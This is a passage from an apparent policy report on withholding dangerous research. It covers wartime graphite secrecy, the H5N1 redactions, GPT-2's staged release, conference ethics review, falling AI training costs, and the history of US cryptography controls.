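The Americans made their graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for its steel industry. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the impurities but concluded that producing purer carbon was practically impossible.

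The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's unpublished figure that purer graphite could work, but they would still have had to obtain it. The figure might have prompted them to look for better material in 1940, before their shortages became worse, so the secrecy may have helped a little. Fermi's figure was close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think he almost certainly got there by mistake, through errors in his experimental design.

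Secrecy probably hindered the Germans' own work too. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–2012

Seventy years later, the US government tried redaction on two studies of H5N1 bird flu in ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted one to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted the other to *Science*. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use biology, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as non-binding advice. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that those involved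 described the move as a first.

The journals and authors reluctantly agreed, provided that public health authorities and other flu researchers who needed the missing details could get them, but nobody managed to set up a system for this. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* reports that withholding information for security reasons brings US export-control law into play, which would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. This effectively left a choice between publishing the details in full and withholding them from almost everyone.

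The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority changed course partly because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not immediately enable an attack. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and other animals, and that other countries might become less willing to cooperate on flu if the US seemed to be hiding useful health information.

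The minority disagreed about the facts as well as the policy. They thought Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original strain, which is highly lethal in people. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to make much use of the mutations. Eighteen experts had read the same manuscript and could not agree on whether it described a dangerous virus, which suggests that journal editors who must make such judgements alone will struggle too.

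The lack of a system for controlled access also influenced the result. One board member said the board would have preferred to keep the redactions but concluded that this wasn't feasible. Michael Osterholm, a flu expert who voted with the minority, complained in a leaked letter that the meeting's agenda was one-sided and designed to produce the reversal. According to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, NIH replied that it had planned the agenda to get the most rigorous review possible. The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and both journals published the studies within about two months.

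Redaction might have achieved little even with a working system for sharing the details. NSABB noted that both groups had used well-known techniques, and by then every flu laboratory knew the experiment could succeed. The board thought institutions should identify dual-use problems early in the research, well before a manuscript is ready for publication.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it to produce disinformation, so it released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and describes what other groups did in the meantime.

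According to Shevlane, producing a trained model requires code, data and compute. OpenAI had published a paper and part of the code, and anyone could collect similar text from the internet. The remaining requirement, compute, would cost about $25,000 to $50,000 from a cloud provider. Any delay in reproducing the model therefore depended on the restraint of everyone who could obtain that much compute, a group that turned out to include students.

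In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model built to write fake news. They held back the largest version but released their training code and gave the full model to researchers who emailed the lead author. He told Shevlane that he looked up each person on Google before replying.

In June an undergraduate in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had spent around 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI staff called him to explain the risks but didn't quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make highly capable AI safe, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that the field needed a habit of caution before more dangerous models arrived.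 Leahy changed his mind and kept his model private, and it later proved much weaker than the original.

Two graduate students at Brown University put a model roughly equivalent to the full GPT-2 online in August. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, mostly on experiments that proved unnecessary, since the first of their ten models was the best. One of them thought a patient person could build such a model for under $10,000. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, partly because similar models were already available.

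Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, and estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could download a comparable model. Companies cooperated more than he might have expected. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule, and Nvidia published the code for an even larger model without its parameters. Companies review papers internally and can stop their staff from releasing a model, whereas university departments have little power to do so. But some companies had reasons to undermine the delay. Google wanted researchers to train large models on its chips, and one of the Brown students said GPT-2 was good marketing for Google.

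The delay provided extra time, but it's hard to say how useful that time was. OpenAI reported in November that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared, so there may have been little harm to prevent. Training a comparable model now costs far less than it did in 2019, so withholding one would delay others for less time.

For GPT-3, which cost at least ten times as much to train, OpenAI chose controlled access and kept the parameters on its own servers. Because OpenAI answered each request itself, it could block a user or tighten its filters after discovering a new kind of misuse, which a staged release does not allow.

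### Impact statements and ethics review at conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and in 2020 one of the largest, NeurIPS, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact. Authors had to discuss the benefits and possible harms of their work, although those with very theoretical papers could write that the question didn't apply. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but they could flag ethical concerns. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, the organisers sent it to ethics advisers.

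Only 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data. Four rejections is very few for a conference that accepted about 1,900 papers that year. But as with the three known HHS reviews of pathogen research, we can't interpret that number without knowing how many submissions were dangerous.

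Prunkl and colleagues had reason to expect that authors would find the task difficult. In an earlier British experiment, a funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some said they felt out of their depth. Later studies of the NeurIPS statements found similar problems. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found that authors varied widely in how specific they were about consequences. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), which collected all the 2020 statements, concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

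NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist. By 2025 the conference was rejecting papers submitted without the checklist. It asks whether authors have discussed harmful uses and whether they describe safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" and explain why, and that answer alone isn't a reason to reject the paper. The checklist probably gets more researchers to think about release, but it leaves the decision to them.

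Timing is the main weakness of conference review. Researchers finish the work before they submit it, and many post the paper and code online at the same time. If the conference then rejects the paper, they lose a publication, but anyone who has downloaded the work still has it. A research community may also lack settled rules for judging a paper's ethics. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM received a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. After a long debate, the organisers published it with a note about their ethical concerns.

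### When publication helps defenders

All of these restrictions also keep information from people who could use it to prevent harm. Shevlane and the political scientist Allan Dafoe examined this trade-off in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) and concluded that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field.

How much publishing a finding helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a good countermeasure exists, how much effort people will put into finding it, and how easily they can get it to everyone at risk.

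Disclosure has worked best for software flaws. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, its maker can often write a fix within days and send it to users at almost no cost. Criminals may already know about the flaw, and publicity pressures companies that would rather ignore it. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed their faith in openness from software security without checking that the same conditions hold. A software update can't make people immune to persuasive lies, and a newly discovered poison may have no antidote. Flu falls in between, since manufacturers can make a vaccine against a new strain, but it takes months.

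The best argument for openness is that secrecy may hinder the weaker defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. A hostile state can usually afford to repeat a secret experiment, while the defenders include hospitals, small companies and academics who can't. Grover's lead author made a version of this argument to Shevlane, saying that it was most dangerous to withhold large models from researchers because they would then have no defence ready when an adversary built one.

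Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes, as Bothe's isolation from Hanle's results illustrates, and it prevents a few companies from deciding alone who may study a powerful technology. Secrecy also often protects less than its supporters think. In autumn 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Many former Manhattan Project scientists argued at the time that there was "no secret to be kept".

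The case for publishing is strong for ideas that several groups could reach independently and for flaws that someone can repair quickly. It is much weaker for a trained model that most attackers couldn't afford to build, when the harm it makes possible has no good countermeasure. Arguments for publishing a paper about such a model don't automatically support publishing its parameters.

### What laboratories hold back now

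Company laboratories have become much more secretive since GPT-2. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training compute out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. This secrecy slows the spread of methods whatever the motive. But a company that is mainly protecting its commercial lead may publish a dangerous result that has no market value and suppress a safety finding that embarrasses it. Google was suspected of such suppression in 2020, when its internal reviewers asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper didn't meet its academic standards.

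The companies have tried to give defenders a head start with models that are good at finding software flaws. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra while releasing the model itself more widely. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis fairly well, because defenders who get the model first can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The advantage lasts only until someone else offers similar abilities without restrictions, and it depends on the chosen users keeping their access secure. Restricting access also leaves out organisations too small or obscure for the company to select, some of which run software that badly needs repair.

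Biologists have since built a small version of the controlled-access system that NSABB lacked in 2012. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that some of the redesigns could get past the software that checks DNA orders. *Science* published the paper, but the team gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they intend to do, and the most hazardous material has the strictest conditions.

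This is a better compromise than the one the H5N1 researchers faced, because defenders can get the details without the details being made public. However, IBBIS controls only its own copy, and someone able to use publicly available protein-design tools could produce similar sequences without requesting access.

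## How fast the cost of a given AI capability falls

How long a withheld model stays out of others' reach depends largely on how fast the cost of making an equivalent falls. Most researchers agree that this cost falls severalfold each year, but their central estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Compute efficiency is the AI performance a developer gets per dollar of compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write it as

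p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money invested, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, p. Better chips improve fₕ, because a dollar buys more operations. Better algorithms improve fₐ, because the same performance takes fewer operations.

Pilz and colleagues' main example is a model that labels photographs. Training one to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms account for most of the fall. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years (1.4× a year), while the number of operations needed for image recognition halved every nine months (2.5× a year). Together, these improvements would cut the cost by about 3.6× a year, or 160× over four years, compared with an actual fall of at least 200×.

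Rising compute efficiency lets more actors reach a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets each actor reach greater capability on the same budget, which they call the performance effect. If a capability costs $100 million to train and the cost falls tenfold every year, a firm with $1 million can afford it after two years and a student with $1,000 after five. By then, a company that still spends $100 million gets what would originally have cost $10 trillion.

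Large spenders therefore tend to encounter new dangers first, and they may have time to prepare defences before others catch up. That time helps less against harms such as new poisons, for which even a better model may not find a cure. Some specialised models were also never expensive. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at only 10²⁰ FLOP. That would take about 70 hours on the chip assumed in the first section.

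### From $100 million to $100,000

If a capability costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of g every year, it will cost C/gᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to a budget B and solving for t gives the wait:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g).

If the cost falls from $100 million to $100,000, C/B is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 6.9. The table uses four published estimates of g. They measure the fall in compute, not in dollars, so the last column adds the improvement in hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts that improvement at about 1.5× more compute per dollar each year.

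| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years at constant chip prices | Years if chips also improve 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 6× | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 16× | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 60× | 1.7 | 1.5 |

An error in the starting cost matters less when the cost falls faster. If the capability really costs $1 billion, the wait at constant chip prices grows by about two years if the cost falls 3× a year, but by less than seven months if it falls 60× a year.

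### Why the estimates differ so much

The 3× rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how much pre-training compute a model needed to predict text to a given standard. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The estimate leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress.

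The 6× rate dates from December 2025 and includes some of those later gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They then had to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to bigger training runs. For this they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same data and methods but differ in training compute, so comparing them shows what compute adds by itself. Their equation is

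C = k ln(F) + b,

where C is now capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises, a developer can reach the same C with less compute. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across the families, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, each year.

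This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

The compute needed to copy an existing capability may fall faster than either study suggests, because a follower already knows that the goal is achievable and can often train on the leader's outputs. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to measure this catch-up progress directly in December 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he grouped models released since 2023 by capability and tracked the least training compute anyone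 had used to reach each level. The median fall across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60×.

Each level contained only a handful of record-setting models, so the results varied widely, from 2× a year at one level to about 30,000× at another. A critic in the comments suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the high figures. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models move some of the computing from training to use. But both Scher and the critic considered 3× a year too low for catch-up progress. Overall, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to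 200×.

Anson Ho, who led the 3× and 6× studies, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is now about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, but he considers the evidence weak. His 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and he accepts that correcting this might lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. He also thinks much of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

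At constant chip prices, the wait in the earlier example ranges from ten years at 2× to 21 months at 50×, so planning around a single rate would be a mistake. A government that can't tolerate being wrong about a particular capability should probably prepare for the fast end of the range.

### Whether small developers get the same gains

The formula assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, it would need over 20,000 times less. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress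 for small developers has not been much faster than the improvement in hardware.

The extrapolation is very long, since none of the experiments went above 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* considered the same possibility and found that the effect looked negligible in its data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown, which seems too strong. It also points out that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might instead find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already try to do.

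*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of slow progress at a fixed budget. It uses several thousand models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the upper limit on the scores developers could achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models also held for later ones. The limit kept rising steadily only in mathematics. If compute requirements were falling sixfold a year for every skill, later models should have exceeded more of these limits.

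The cost of a capability could therefore drop quickly from $100 million to a few million, then more slowly as the training runs get smaller. It could also fall much faster for mathematics than for other skills.

### Seven years of GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019, has the longest series of actual prices. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, has repeatedly tried to match it for less money. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives the price of Karpathy's 2024 attempt. Karpathy then published nanochat, a small program that trains a complete chatbot. Willison's *nanochat* reports that the program's first version slightly outperformed GPT-2 after 12 hours on hardware renting for about $24 an hour. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figure for January 2026, and the program's documentation extends the series to March.

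| Date | Approximate cost | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $43,000 | OpenAI's original: 168 hours on 32 Google chips |
| 2024 | $672 | Karpathy's first full replication |
| 2025 | $290 | *nanochat*, first version: 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips |
| January 2026 | $73 | *nanochat*: 3.04 hours on the same hardware |
| March 2026 | $48 | *nanochat*: 2.02 hours on the same hardware |

The cost of training a model that matches GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 900 in seven years, or 2.6× a year. It might be only $15 on spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at any moment. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 run matched GPT-2 on one test, while the 2026 runs matched its average score across 22 tests.

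Gundlach broke down the savings up to 2024. Chips had become roughly ten times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy needed about a third as many operations, mostly because he used better data and repeated it less. The remaining factor of a little over two probably came from keeping the chips busier. Gundlach warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, but hardware seems to have mattered more than algorithms at this scale. Data still matters, since switching to a different training dataset produced most of the drop from 3.04 hours to 2.02 on *nanochat*'s leaderboard.

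A public contest to train a smaller version of GPT-2 shows how much the choice of dates can affect the calculated rate of improvement. METR (2026) found that 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold improvement, or more than sixfold a year. Gundlach spread roughly the same gain over the seven years since 2019 and got 1.6-fold a year. Anyone can copy the winning code, but the contest's founder has said some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models.

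### Cheaper routes than training from scratch

Most people who want a capable model can download an open-weight one instead of training their own, so how soon they get a new capability depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the lag at a few months to a year. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average of about three months. Both figures rely on benchmarks, so they may understate the lag if developers have tuned open models to do well on tests. By November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop.

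If training costs fall sixfold each year, a capability that costs $100 million to train takes nearly four years to come within a $100,000 budget. But if a developer publishes the parameters of a comparable model after nine months, everyone else's training cost drops to zero that day. This depends on a few well-funded developers continuing to publish, and they could stop.

Fine-tuning the downloaded model costs little, about $8 in the first section's ten-billion-parameter example. Fine-tuning a model the size of Willison's on the same 100 million tokens would take about 11 chip-hours, or $34 at the $3 an hour that *nanochat* assumes for 2026. Reinforcement learning costs more, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. Fine-tuning works best when the original model already has most of the knowledge the task requires.

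Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT that, according to Epoch AI, kept 97 per cent of the original's capability for 3 per cent of the training compute. In early 2025 the Stanford-led s1 project fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $20 at today's rate, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on some competition mathematics. Larger developers may also use distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers for training.

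A company can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding its model's reasoning, but these measures don't work once the model's parameters are public. Distillation also generally requires a stronger model to learn from, so it is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

Developers can also train a model across computers in different places. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need fast connections and usually sit in one building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for a hundred steps or more before the sites combine their changes over the internet. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the same size as the first section's example. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest such runs used about a thousandth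 of the compute of frontier runs, although they were growing faster. Spreading the work across sites doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it mainly helps people who can gather many chips but have no data centre. It could also make a large project harder to notice.

### What the headline figures leave out

The $48 for a GPT-2-class model covers only two hours of chip rental. METR points out that the contest's history includes only the 77 attempts that set records and omits those that failed. For larger models, too, the cost of the final training run leaves out the experiments that preceded it. Epoch AI thought that most of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and a much smaller part to final training runs.

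OpenAI and Anthropic also each spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. Estimates of training compute usually count only the finished model. If a developer distilled it from a larger model, the estimate leaves out the larger model's compute and makes the new model's training look more efficient than it was.

Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs are difficult engineering projects, so a developer needs skilled staff as well as chips to train a good model. The best-paid researchers tend to discover improvements first, and their employers increasingly keep them secret.

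Someone who copies a published method can avoid some of these costs by skipping the failed experiments that led to it and using any free datasets. The omissions therefore matter most for new capabilities and for methods that companies have kept to themselves, and much less for a student repeating a well-documented method.

The headline figures also exclude the cost of running a trained model, which is falling too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition between sellers, they attributed about 3× a year to algorithmic progress. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, prices fell 31× a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7× for the lowest. As of November 2025, open-weight models offered the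 best value at low and middle prices, while closed models had the highest scores.

Running a model well can still be expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Developers can lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. Someone with a small training budget might instead make up for a weaker model by letting it work longer on each problem, which is affordable for a single important task but not for a service with millions of users.

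### The frontier keeps getting dearer

While old capabilities get cheaper, the cost of reaching new ones is rising. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, according to Pilz and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year and that the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute per dollar improves by 1.5× a year, spending on those runs must be growing by about 3.3× a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at the rental price given in the first section, and at that growth rate the cost would pass $1 billion in under two years. Using the best models is also getting more expensive, by 3× to 18× a year in Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' data, because they are larger and reason for longer.

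Each new generation therefore starts further from an ordinary budget. If costs fall 6× a year at constant chip prices, a $1 billion capability takes about 5.1 years to reach $100,000, compared with 3.9 years for one that starts at $100 million. But costs keep falling, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this could eventually bring catastrophically dangerous models within reach of small clusters that nobody monitors.

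## What happened when cryptography and DNA synthesis became cheap

Costs have already fallen in cryptography and DNA synthesis as they are now falling in AI. In both fields, governments and institutions relied on gatekeeping when the work needed rare equipment or expertise, and they kept relying on it after small groups could afford to do the work alone.

### Cryptography: grants, threats and voluntary review

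Cryptography is the science of scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until the mid-1970s, the most advanced American work took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Users of older systems had to agree on a secret key before they could communicate securely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which removed this requirement. Each person has two linked keys, publishes the one that scrambles messages and keeps the other, which unscrambles them, secret. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical version of the idea.

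The National Science Foundation (NSF) had helped pay for this research, and two NSA officials visited NSF in spring 1977 to discuss future grants. In both accounts of what followed, NSA could review proposals but not veto them. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that an NSF officer agreed to send cryptography proposals to NSA for review but would not accept an objection without reasons. A declassified NSA history describes NSF as less receptive, letting NSA comment on technical merit but refusing it any control over grants.

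NSA had already missed its best opportunity. According to the same history, it had reviewed Rivest's proposal before the RSA work, but the proposal was worded so generally that the reviewers "did not spot the threat" and returned it without comment. In the first section's terms, the review had adequate coverage but failed at detection. Better reviewers might not have helped much, since Rivest himself may not have known what he would find.

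In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private individual, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its authors might be breaking arms-export law by publishing on cryptography. Hellman and two of his students were due to present papers at one of its conferences that October. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed many of those involved, writes that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman in court, but said the university couldn't go to jail for him. On the lawyer's advice, the students stood on stage while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action, and NSA said Meyer had acted on his own.

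The NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then sought a law under which a government board could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. Congress and the White House wanted fewer restrictions on trade, and the proposal failed. The government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one of them from George Davida at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, but lifted both orders in 1978 after protests.

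Inman raised funding again in 1980, when he wrote to NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. NSA believed that publishing the likely results would seriously damage national security, and it offered to discuss funding the work. Adleman protested because he feared that his research would end up classified. NSF approved his grant that December on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a change, which delayed his money until September 1981. NSA's leverage was weak because the researchers had another funder. It had more success with the Office of Naval Research, which had also helped pay for RSA and agreed to coordinate future grants with NSA.

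The lasting compromise was a norm of voluntary review before publication. A group convened by the American Council on Education, with NSA's general counsel among its nine members, rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors send manuscripts to NSA when they submitted them to a journal. NSA could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee or publish anyway. Davida dissented, partly because he thought a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

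By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. Conditions for review were about as favourable as they could be. Wallerstein notes that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and that NSA understood the subject as well as the researchers did. NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it expected the danger to grow as private companies drew more people into cryptography. AI research is much larger, and the NeurIPS conference alone accepts many times as many papers a year as cryptography produced then.

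Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used the system for about a decade before it "fell apart" because cryptography had acquired so many uses. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the system as still in effect. Both accounts could be right if the procedure still formally existed after most authors had stopped using it.

### Export controls and the personal computer

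By the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could run strong encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Zimmermann hadn't needed a grant, an employer or a journal, so the controls of the 1970s could not stop him.

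The government still had leverage over companies because they wanted to sell their products abroad. US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies usually needed a licence to export it. From 1992, they could export mass-market software much more easily if its keys were only 40 bits long.

Key length matters because someone without the key can try every possibility. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes how an MIT undergraduate broke a 40-bit key in eight days in January 1996 with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tested 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all.

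The same machine would have taken 2¹⁶ times as long, or about 2,750 years, to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard. In 1998 a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 found such a key in 56 hours. But users could move to 128-bit keys at almost no cost, which made this kind of search infeasible. Cheaper computing therefore broke the weak encryption that the government let companies export, but had little effect on the strong encryption that the government was trying to contain.

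### What the delay was worth

The controls slowed the spread of encryption, and the National Research Council thought the effect was significant. American companies dominated the world software market, and few foreign companies offered encryption built into everyday programs. A survey had found 1,181 cryptographic products worldwide by March 1996, but several of the foreign ones the council looked at were badly designed, including a British product that accepted keys a single character long. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the controls, because few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal.

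The delay mostly affected foreign companies and smaller governments that relied on ready-made American software. Major powers designed their own systems, and some foreign targets of US intelligence already used practically unbreakable encryption. Like the funding restriction on stem cells, the export rules most affected those with the fewest alternatives.

The export restrictions also weakened Americans' security. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, used the weaker encryption allowed for export in its downloadable version, because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used that version than the stronger one sold in shops. *Encryption and the Consequences of Public Policy*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, traces two serious flaws that researchers found in 2015 to the same restrictions. The flaws let an attacker force modern systems to fall back on the weak keys of the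 1990s, which software still supported long after the restrictions had ended.

In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave a copy of each chip's key with the government. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it the following year, and the scheme never recovered. In 1996 a federal court ruled that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list. His administration removed nearly all remaining export restrictions on retail encryption products in September 1999. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), which favours strong encryption, largely credits a campaign by companies and privacy groups for these changes. Even without the campaign, the growing supply of foreign products had made the restrictions hard to defend.

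Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the harm was smaller than he had feared, because foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt the new methods. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. He added that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect American businesses. Outsiders can't check how much intelligence NSA lost, and Inman was speaking just as demand was rising. In autumn 2014 Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default, and the director of the FBI complained that this could seriously hinder criminal investigations. Some of the feared harm therefore came decades later, after the same technology had made online banking and shopping possible.

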